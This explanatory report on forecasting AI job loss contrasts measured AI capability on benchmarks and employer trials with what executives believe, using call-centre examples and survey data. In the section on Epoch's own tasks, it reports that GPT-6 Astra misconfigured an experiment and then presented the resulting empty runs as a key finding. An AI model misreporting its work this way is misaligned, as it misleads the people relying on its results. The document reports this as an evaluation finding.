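# Separating perceived from demonstrated AI capability in forecasts of job loss

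## Why a job-loss forecast needs two separate inputs

Forecasts of job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how many people will lose a job, or never be hired, because AI does the work instead. They draw on tests of what AI systems can do and on records of what employers have done, such as layoff announcements. These sources often lead to different estimates, because many employers cut staff or stop hiring based on what they expect AI to do, sometimes before anyone has measured what it does in their own offices. A forecaster therefore needs one estimate of what AI can do and a separate one of what employers believe it can do.

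An invented employer will serve to define the terms. A call centre has 100 agents. A vendor says that its AI system resolves 70% of calls without a person, and the firm cuts 70 posts. Some months later the firm measures the system on its own calls and finds that it resolves 40%. The other 60% of calls need 60 agents, the firm has 30, and it hires 30 back. Someone who counts layoff announcements records 70 jobs lost to AI. The lasting figure is 40. (The arithmetic assumes that the number of calls stays the same and that all calls take equally long.)

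The 40% is the system's *demonstrated capability*, meaning what somebody has measured an AI system doing on real or realistic work, to a stated standard, at a stated date. The 70% is its *perceived capability*, meaning what employers, investors or the public believe AI can do now or will do soon. *Displacement* is a lasting fall in the number of people employed to do some work because AI does it, here 40 posts. The 30 refilled posts are a *reversal*, and would be even if the firm had hired different people or changed the job title. All 70 cuts were *anticipatory*, since the firm made them before anyone had shown that the system could do the work there. That includes the 40 that lasted, because the term describes only the order of events, and a firm can cut early and turn out to be right.

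*Exposure* is a rating of how much of an occupation's work AI could in principle do or speed up. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, follow the usual rule, under which a task is exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. A task gets 1 point if a general-purpose system could achieve that saving alone, half a point if it would need extra software, links to the firm's own systems or the ability to read images, and nothing otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time. If a call-centre agent spends 50% of the day on tasks worth 1 point, 30% on tasks worth half a point and 20% on tasks worth nothing, the score is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. The half point is a convention, and the same job would score 0.5 if those tasks got no credit and 0.8 if they got full credit. None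 of these scores depends on whether the call centre has bought an AI system or how many calls that system resolves, and Mouchel and colleagues warn that exposure "is not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages".

Official statistics use a similar word, "displaced", for something else. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts anyone aged 20 or over who reports losing or leaving a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. About 7.4 million people met that definition between 2023 and 2025. The count is not limited to losses caused by AI, and it includes people whose employers later refilled their jobs. In the invented call centre, it would include all 70 dismissed agents, but nobody if the firm had shrunk by not replacing people who left.

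### Tasks, jobs and hires that never happen

Resolving a caller's billing question is one task in an agent's job, which may also include calming angry customers or noticing that ten callers have reported the same fault. A system that takes over 40% of the calls therefore does not necessarily take over 40% of the job. If it resolves the quick calls, and the calls it passes on take twice as long, then the calls it resolves took up only a quarter of the agents' time. Of its 100 agents, the firm still needs 75 rather than 60, so the lasting loss is 25 jobs.

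Demand can raise or lower the figure. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI takes over 90% of a job then everyone does the other 10%. If lawyers no longer have to review routine documents, they may give better advice at a lower price and attract more clients, or the same amount of legal work may need fewer lawyers. Gans argues that the outcome depends on how the remaining tasks fit together and on how many new customers a lower price attracts, neither of which appears in a list of exposed tasks.

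Test results can also mislead forecasters. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI answers to more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and the graders judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, instead uses whole freelance projects, such as an animated advertisement or a floor plan with renders. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system did at least as well as the paid professional on 15.8% of these projects. The two tests also used different models and grading standards, so the gap between 60% and 15.8% isn't due only to the size of the work. Still, a forecaster who used the 60% figure to predict job loss would be far off. Even the freelance projects are tidier than most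 jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that such benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

Headcount can also fall without layoffs. If 30 of the 100 agents resign over a year and the firm replaces none of them, it ends the year with 70 agents without announcing any job cuts. Would-be applicants lose out because the vacancies are never advertised. *Displacement* as defined above includes them.

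The size of this effect relative to layoffs depends on the setting, but a simulation gives some idea. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which AI workers who cost 70% of the human wage compete with people for openings at firms that begin with 250 positions. Human employment ended 12.2 workers lower than in the same simulation without AI. When dismissals were made impossible, it still ended 5.0 lower, because AI workers filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey of German firms, 31.3% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, while 5.5% expected it to increase hiring and 63% expected no effect.

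### The chain from capability to headcount

The call centre's story has five stages, and different evidence bears on each.

| Stage | In the call centre | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system resolves 40% of calls | Tests on real work to a stated standard, best of all on the firm's own work |
| Belief | Managers expect 70% | Surveys of managers, vendors' claims, statements to investors |
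| Decision | The firm cuts 70 posts | Announcements, hiring plans, the reasons managers give |
| Headcount | Staff fall from 100 to 30 | Payroll records, household surveys |
| Reversal or persistence | The firm refills 30 posts and 40 stay gone | Later payrolls and job adverts for the same work, under any title |

Each stage only loosely constrains the next. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that capability does not imply adoption. Whether a firm uses a system that works depends on what the system costs, what data the firm has, what rules it must follow, whether staff accept the system and what managers believe about it. Managers can also believe that AI is achieving more than it is. John Graham, who directs a survey of chief financial officers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity that executives now see from AI is more a wish than a fact.

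Causation can also run backwards along the chain. Lee notes that labour shortages and rising wages can lead firms to invest in AI. A call centre that cannot find enough agents may install an AI system because its staff has already shrunk, and an analyst who sees fewer agents beside a new system can easily conclude that the system caused the decline.

Headcount is the stage with the best official data, but so far those data are consistent with a wide range of effects. Most studies that compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones have found no clear relative fall in employment, but this does not show that no jobs were lost. American workers report that generative AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) used this range to calculate how employment would respond if *pass-through*,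 the share of saved hours that ends up as fewer employees, were 100%. The answer was 0.36, on a scale that relates the fall in employment to the share of working time that people spend using AI. They then re-estimated one of the well-known comparisons and found that the data allowed a response as high as 0.39, so complete pass-through was still within the margin of error. The calculation assumes that every occupation responds alike and that AI hours rise in proportion to measured use, and either assumption could be wrong.

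Reversals of AI-related job cuts take longer to see than the cuts themselves, and a refilled job may have a new title. Klarna and Ford have both returned work to people after giving it to AI tools, but *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that nobody really knows how common such cases are.

### Two opposite errors

Suppose a firm has *N* agents, its managers believe AI can handle a share *p* of calls, and AI actually handles a share *d*. Under the simple assumptions of the example, the firm first cuts *pN* posts. If *p* is larger than *d*, it later refills (*p* − *d*)*N* of them, and *dN* stay gone. If *p* is smaller than *d*, for instance 20% and 40% at a firm with 100 agents, the firm cuts 20 posts, and another 20 are at risk once its managers notice what the system can do. An analyst who has only *p* or only *d* will get either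 the early cuts or the lasting loss wrong.

One error is to treat job cuts as proof that AI can do the work. Suppose an analyst reads the announcements of 100 call centres like this one, with 10,000 agents in all, concludes that AI does 70% of the work, and forecasts 7,000 lasting job losses when the true number is 4,000. Early cuts of this kind appear to be common. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reports a global survey of executives, and *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in the newsletter The Work Forward, gives the breakdown. Of 1,006 executives, 39% reported low to moderate headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* (Hoque, Davenport and Scade) describes what seems to be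 the same survey and reports that only 2% of organisations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use.

Executives' stated reasons for job cuts are weak evidence. Hoque and colleagues think many announcements are *AI washing*, meaning that a firm describes ordinary restructuring in AI language to reassure investors. If so, some of the 60% who reported cuts would have made them anyway, and those cuts are not evidence about *p* or *d*.

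The opposite error is to conclude from weak test results that no cuts will follow. A system that fails on 60% of calls can still permanently replace 40 posts in the call centre, and managers who have never seen the test results can cut 30 more. Pluralistic's *AI can't do your job* (2025), a blog post by Cory Doctorow, avoids this error by arguing that AI cannot do the work but a salesman can convince the boss that it can. This argument separates belief from capability, but its weakness is that it treats capability as fixed and close to zero. Belief also does not always lead to cuts. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, and 14% reported a year later that it had.

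### Beliefs that come true later

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI. Hoque and colleagues recount that he presented them as a bet on where the technology was going and conceded that some of the posts came from overhiring in the pandemic. Such a decision may look unjustified on the evidence available that month, but it may not look so in 2028, because demonstrated capability, *d*, is rising quickly.

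When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best system matched the professionals on 2.5% of projects, and less than a year later the figure was 15.8%. The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to an employer's own trial. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The best two scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt at Epoch, AI had failed every task. The newest models still fall short, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

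Mertens and colleagues report that the share of failures on their text-based tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the call centre's system improved at the same rate, its failures would fall from 60% of calls to 30% in two to three years, and the vendor's false claim of 70% would have become true. This is only an illustration, since it applies a rate from written tasks to telephone calls. Mertens and colleagues also regard their projections as an upper bound, because they assume that recent progress continues without slowing.

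Exposure scores go out of date for the same reason. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that the most widely cited set rates jobs against what GPT-4 could do in 2023, and that researchers still use those scores in new analyses. When another team applied the same scoring rules with three newer models as the raters, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

Every number in a forecast, and the forecast itself, therefore needs a date. For the call centre, a one-year headcount projection should start from 40%. Three years ahead, 70% is a reasonable possibility, and some of the 30 agents the firm rehired may lose their jobs again.

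## Establishing what AI can do on real work

The call centre learned its 40% by running the system on its own calls. Forecasters who cover a whole occupation rarely have such a trial, so they rely on tests that other people ran on other work. Exam-style benchmarks are the weakest evidence of whether AI could replace a worker. Tests that grade a single deliverable, such as a memo or a spreadsheet, are stronger evidence, and tests on whole paid projects are stronger still. A test like the call centre's, in which an employer sets its own tasks and marks them by its own standard, comes closest to a manager's decision. Randomised trials in workplaces give the best evidence of what AI changes in practice, but they usually compare workers who have AI with colleagues who lack it, so they measure how much AI helps workers more than whether it could replace them.

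### Exams and single deliverables

Exam-style benchmarks set problems whose answers a program can check. Their designers have already defined the problem and gathered the material for solving it, which in most jobs is part of the work. Some newer benchmarks come closer to office work by having the model operate a computer. On one of them, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra model, which needed about 40 minutes for each task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Such scores are useful for comparing models and showing when an ability arrived, but they cannot be converted into the share of a job that AI can do. In most jobs, as Mollick notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), using a computer is only one task among many.

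OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) tests AI models on producing work deliverables rather than answering questions. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them. Other professionals then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on this measure.

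On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 matched the professional 2.5% of the time. Much of the gap between this and its GDPval result probably comes from differences in the tasks. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, describe GDPval's tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. They think near-human results on these tasks show how much AI could assist people, not whether it could finish a project alone.

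The choice of tasks also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to benchmarks that pick fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the strongest models, but labour forecasters also need tasks from the omitted fields, because people who work in them can lose their jobs too.

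### Whole paid projects

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work at an average of $41 each, added some projects from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects after several rounds of review. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and represent more than 6,000 hours of labour. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

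An AI agent receives the brief and the files and works alone. Three human judges then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The team first tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

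The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every deliverable fails. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and some deliverables failed in several ways. For example, a video ran for 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

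By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, which covered only 218 projects because the U.S. government restricted access to the model before the team had finished. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The small number of projects creates more uncertainty than this discrepancy does. If the 240 projects were a random sample of a larger pool, 38 successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 21%.

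Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from changes in how the agents were set up. In the October tests, GPT-5 passed four projects when it worked through a command line and two when it had to operate a graphical desktop. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. A job-loss forecast can reasonably count models and set-up together, since an employer would use both, but the full rise overstates how fast the models themselves improved.

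The July figure is already out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new models on November 9. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports from the company's published comparisons that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, against about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe adds that this score is not the share of the world's jobs that will disappear, and doubts that the recent doubling, roughly every three months, can be projected to 2030 on a scale that ends at 100%. Some summaries are outdated, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still describes scores in the low single digits. It also labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Outsiders can examine only 10 of the projects, because the team keeps the other 230 private to stop them from leaking into models' training data.

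Even a score of 100% on the Remote Labor Index would leave much remote work untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with the client, such as tutoring, jobs that require a team, such as project management, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. A forecaster cannot fill these gaps by assuming that AI will automate short tasks first. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index did not drop as projects took people longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

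### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI's test is smaller but closer to an employer's decision. Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) report that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help. Staff marked the work on a rubric where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

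Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, which Hong and colleagues count as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. The Remote Labor Index passes or fails each deliverable as a whole, and none of Epoch's 11 tasks would have passed under that rule. The 65% is a share of rubric items and the index's 41.3% is a share of projects, so plotting them on the same axis would make no sense.

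The items the models missed also tended to be the harder ones. AI could generate promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Even with many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart. Someone who knows the work can see both mistakes, but a manager who only counts finished documents would miss them.

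When Hong repeated the exercise in November, six models fell short, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which hold the top two places on Epoch's index of general capability. Ranking first on a benchmark index therefore does not guarantee that a demanding employer could hand its work over to a model.

Epoch's result is also limited, because it covers 11 tasks at a single research organisation with high standards and its average leaves out one task that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which a forecaster who looked only at the average would miss.

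### Average success and dependable success

Suppose two systems each resolve 80% of a call centre's billing questions. One handles four types of question perfectly and always fails on the fifth. The other fails on one question in five at random. With the first system, the firm can send the fifth type to people and leave the rest to the system. With the second, somebody has to check every answer, because any could be wrong. The firm's staffing needs therefore differ greatly between the two systems, even though their average success rates are the same.

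Epoch allowed only one attempt per task, so its results cannot show whether a model that did well would do so again. Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its launch, found that it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps no longer appear as simple errors and are harder to describe. A firm needs to know which cases the model handles badly before it can send them to people.

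Small error rates also add up over a long piece of work. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time, if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

The time an AI saves depends on how often it succeeds and how long a person takes to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person *H* hours, checking the AI's version takes *C* hours, and the AI succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the expected human time is *C* + (1 − *s*)*H*, so the firm saves time only when *C* is less than *sH*. If the AI succeeds on half of its attempts at a two-hour task, checking has to take less than an hour. If checking takes half an hour, the person spends 1.5 hours on average, which saves 25% of the time, compared with 50% if checking took no time. The saving is larger if the person can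 repair a failed attempt without starting again, and smaller if some errors get past the check and cause trouble later.

Benchmarks can understate how long it takes to check AI work. Judges for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to assess a deliverable, compared with 11.5 hours for the median project. But they only had to reach a verdict, and they had a professional's finished version for comparison, which a client would not have. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was malformed. To catch this, a client would have to open the 3D file and know what to look for.

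Having another AI system check the work does not yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human judges' overall pass rate of about 3% on earlier models. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Forecasters can therefore use AI-graded scores to compare models, but should not treat them as the share of work a client would accept.

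Attempts cost money as well as time. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, compared with an average of $633 when a professional did the work. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would have cost about $363. These are upper limits, because many attempts finish below the cap. Kan and colleagues argue more generally that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2, and that stronger, more expensive models will widen this gap.

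### Trials in workplaces

The output recorded in field trials already reflects the time workers spend checking and correcting AI's work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

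*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which three companies randomly assigned access to an AI coding assistant among 4,867 software developers. Developers who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide, from about 6% to 46%. A 2025 trial by the evaluator METR found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI.

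These trials tested tools that suggested text to a person, and they ended before today's agents existed. A good trial takes months to run and longer to publish, so the strongest workplace evidence usually covers old models. A forecaster can still learn from it which workers gain most and how much of a laboratory result carries over to an office, but not what share of calls a 2026 agent would resolve without a human worker.

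### What to record

A capability figure is safe to reuse only with a record of what it measured. The record needs to include the task, the standard, the model, the date, the amount of human help and the failure rate. The entry for the standard should include who judged the work, since an AI judge can triple a score, and the entry for the model should include its tools and budget. The table gives these details for two of the results above.

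| Entry | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 240 freelance projects, median 11.5 hours for a professional | 11 tasks in five areas of Epoch's work |
| Standard | Human judges think a reasonable client would accept the work | Epoch's rubric for its own employees |
| Model | Claude Fable 5, with up to 24 hours, a $150 budget and a critic agent | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, one attempt per task |
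| Date | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Human help | None after the brief and files | None after the context a new employee would get |
| Failure rate | 84.2% of projects | All tasks needed revision; 35% of rubric items missed on average |

It is better to record failures than successes because people still have to deal with the failures. Improving from 90% to 95% success halves the number of cases that come back to staff, though the change looks small as a success rate.

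The call centre's vendor would have struggled to fill in these entries for its 70% claim. A vendor might have measured such a figure on another client's simpler calls, or counted callers who gave up as resolved. A forecaster who finds entries left blank should treat the number as evidence of perceived capability and leave it out of estimates of demonstrated capability.

### Why a good deployment can beat the test

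Test scores can also understate what AI can do on real work, because a benchmark pools many kinds of work while an employer can choose which kind to hand over. For example, Epoch partly automates its basic charts, even though no model met its standard on the 11 tasks in the test.

The call centre could do the same. Suppose a third of its calls are password resets, and the system resolves 90% of those and 15% of all other calls, which gives the measured average of 40%. If the firm sends every call to the system, the system fails on 60% of them. If the firm sends only the password resets, the system resolves 30% of all calls and fails on about 3%. The firm gives up a quarter of the possible savings but avoids nearly all the failures. A forecaster who knows only the 40% average cannot see this option, which is a good reason to ask for results by type of task.

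Employers can also change the work to suit the system. A benchmark has to keep the task as a person once did it, with the same brief and files, and the system usually can't ask questions. A firm can rewrite its instructions, connect the system to its records and let staff step in partway through. It can keep improving this arrangement for months, whereas the models Epoch tested had one attempt at work they had never done before.

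The Remote Labor Index may hold AI to a stricter standard than the market does. It requires work at least as good as an experienced freelancer's, because that is what the client originally paid for. Some clients would accept a plainer logo or a rougher floor plan for a tenth of the price. Freelancers would lose those jobs even though the benchmark counts the AI's work as a failure.

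## Measuring what employers expect of AI

The invented call centre cut 70 posts because its managers believed the vendor. Forecasters can learn of such beliefs most directly by asking managers. Three surveys are especially useful because the researchers asked managers both what they think AI has done and what they expect it to do.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) combines four national panels of executives, three of which belong to central banks. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards et al., 2026) uses The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) presents the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey.

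| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues | Tinkoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 734 US finance executives | Staff at all levels in organisations that use AI: 1,753 in 2025 and 1,521 in 2026 |
| Dates | November 2025 to January 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 | June to July 2025, and May to June 2026 |
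| Question | AI's effect on the number of employees over the past three years and the next three | The same, for the past and next 12 months | The same, for the past and next year |
| Answers | Five bands, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5% | Seven bands, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10% | Seven bands, from a fall of more than 20% to a rise of more than 20% |

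None of these questions asks what share of the work AI can do, so the answers combine beliefs about capability with plans for using it. A manager who thinks AI could handle 70% of calls but has no budget for it this year would truthfully answer "no change". The answers are closer to the number of cuts a firm expects to make (*pN* in the earlier formula) than to *p* itself.

### Little effect so far, more expected

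In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, staff recruit the British and American executives by telephone and confirm their positions, and the executives take part unpaid. This guards against impostors, who can make up as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups, by one estimate.

More than 90% of the executives said AI had not changed their firm's headcount over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. Over the next three years, 63% expected no effect on employment and 26% expected a fall. The average forecast was a fall of 0.7%, which Yotzov and colleagues convert into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The executives also expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4%.

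The expectations behind the 0.7% average differed widely between countries. British executives expected a fall of 1.4% and American ones a fall of 1.2%, while German and Australian executives expected almost no change. Yotzov and colleagues weight the four countries by number of responses, so Germany, with about 2,500 firms, counts for more than the United States, with about 1,000. For a US forecast, 1.2% is therefore a better starting point than 0.7%.

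The averages also depend on how the researchers converted bands into numbers. They counted a fall of less than 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. The 18% of firms in the smaller band therefore contribute about 0.45 percentage points to the average fall, and the 8% in the larger band contribute 0.6. If firms in the larger band expected cuts of 15%, the average would be close to 1.3% instead of 0.7%. A few firms planning deep cuts can thus affect the average more than many planning shallow ones, but a survey with a top band of "more than 5%" doesn't show how deep those cuts are.

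Executives expected about two thirds of the reduction in employment from AI to come from hiring fewer people and only one third from more people leaving, so layoff counts would miss most of it. The evidence for this split is thin. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) states it without qualification, but the researchers asked only a sixth of the British sample, and only the firms in that group that expected AI to reduce employment. That probably leaves 100 to 150 firms.

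About 3,000 US employees answered the same questions in December 2025. They expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, and to increase productivity by less than half as much as US executives expected. Executives set headcount, so their answers are a better guide than employees' answers to what firms plan.

Executives use AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% don't use it at work at all, so much of what they believe about it must come from staff, vendors and the news. Their expectations also change quickly. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, and by the following winter they expected a 1.4% cut.

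### Half a million fewer jobs

Finance executives in the CFO Survey expected AI to reduce US employment by 501,836 jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Baslandze and colleagues calculated this number by taking each firm's expected percentage change, weighting the firms to match the national mix of firm sizes and sectors, and applying the results to official employment totals.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 262,279 to 741,394. It accounts for the chance that a different set of firms would have given different answers, but not for the possibility that executives as a group are wrong about AI, which no statistical interval from a single survey could capture.

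About three quarters of the expected losses are in finance and in high-skill services such as information, education and professional services. The intervals for manufacturing and construction, and for low-skill services, include zero. Firms with 500 or more employees expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7%, while smaller firms expected slight growth.

The CFOs expected a fall of slightly less than 0.4% for 2026, which agrees with the executives in *Firm Data on AI*, who expected a fall of 1.2% over three years, or about 0.4% a year. The two groups come from different panels but answered in the same winter, so their agreement is good evidence of what American executives believed at the time, though it adds little evidence about whether they were right.

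Press coverage made these numbers sound more dramatic. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reports that 44% of the finance chiefs planned AI-related job cuts. In the paper, 44% described any role or responsibility that AI had replaced or would replace. Those firms expected AI to reduce their employment by only 0.55% in 2026, since a firm can use AI for a role and still keep the employee. The "9x" compares the CFOs' 502,000 with about 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025. The 502,000 is a net change in employment, which includes hires that firms don't make, so the two numbers would differ even if nothing changed between the years.

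### Gains that do not appear in revenue

The CFO Survey also offers a way to check executives' beliefs against their own other answers. Baslandze and colleagues asked how much AI had changed output per worker, and call the answer the reported gain. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated an implied gain from those two answers:

*implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI*

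Growth in output per worker is roughly output growth minus employment growth. If a call centre's finance chief says that AI raised revenue by 1% and reduced employment by 0.5%, the implied gain in output per worker is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5%. If the same person says that AI raised output per worker by 3%, the revenue and staffing figures account for only half of the reported gain.

The averages in the *Internet Appendix* to the paper show such a gap in both years:

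| Average gain due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The table shows that the executives' answers about productivity were more optimistic than their answers about revenue and jobs. Angelo describes this as a gap between perceived and actual gains, but the implied gain also came from the executives, not from company accounts.

Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely explanation is delay. Staff may finish tasks faster while the firm is still experimenting and reorganising, with the extra revenue coming later, as it did with office computing. In support, they note that the gain executives reported for 2025 closely matches the implied gain they expected for 2026 in all four broad sectors. Many firms were also just starting with AI when surveyed. The median firm had spent about $2,000 on it in the previous year and expected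 to spend $35,000 in the next.

The rival explanation is that executives overestimate what AI is doing for them, because they hear that a report took an hour instead of a day and assume that the whole firm has sped up. The match between the two years does not rule this out, because the 2026 figure is itself an expectation. Optimistic executives who assumed that revenue would soon catch up would produce the same pattern. Baslandze and colleagues list respondents' optimism among the survey's limits. They checked the CFOs' past forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and costs against outcomes, but not their forecasts of AI's effects.

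McKinsey's respondents show a similar gap. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Both explanations fit this result too, but so do more mundane ones. People may spend the time they save on work that brings in no money, or competition may force firms to pass on the savings in lower prices.

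Repeating the CFO questions after 2026 would help show whether delay or overestimation better explains the gap between reported and implied gains. If delay is the main cause, the revenue and employment changes that executives report should imply a gain of about 1.8% for 2026. If the implied gain is still near 0.6% while the reported gain has risen to 3%, overestimation becomes the better explanation. Company accounts would provide a stronger test than another round of self-reports.

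Whether the AI gains employers expect will eventually arrive matters for job forecasts. Job cuts based on those gains may last if the gains are only late, but firms will have to reverse the cuts if the gains never arrive.

### When developers misjudged their own speed

Software developers are among the few workers whose beliefs about AI have been checked against timed work. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. METR (2026) restates the result as a 19% increase in task time with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

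The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, a gap that Dubach (2026) puts at 39 points. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took them about 71 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 48. They made this error while judging their own work on code they knew, and an executive judging a whole firm has much less to go on.

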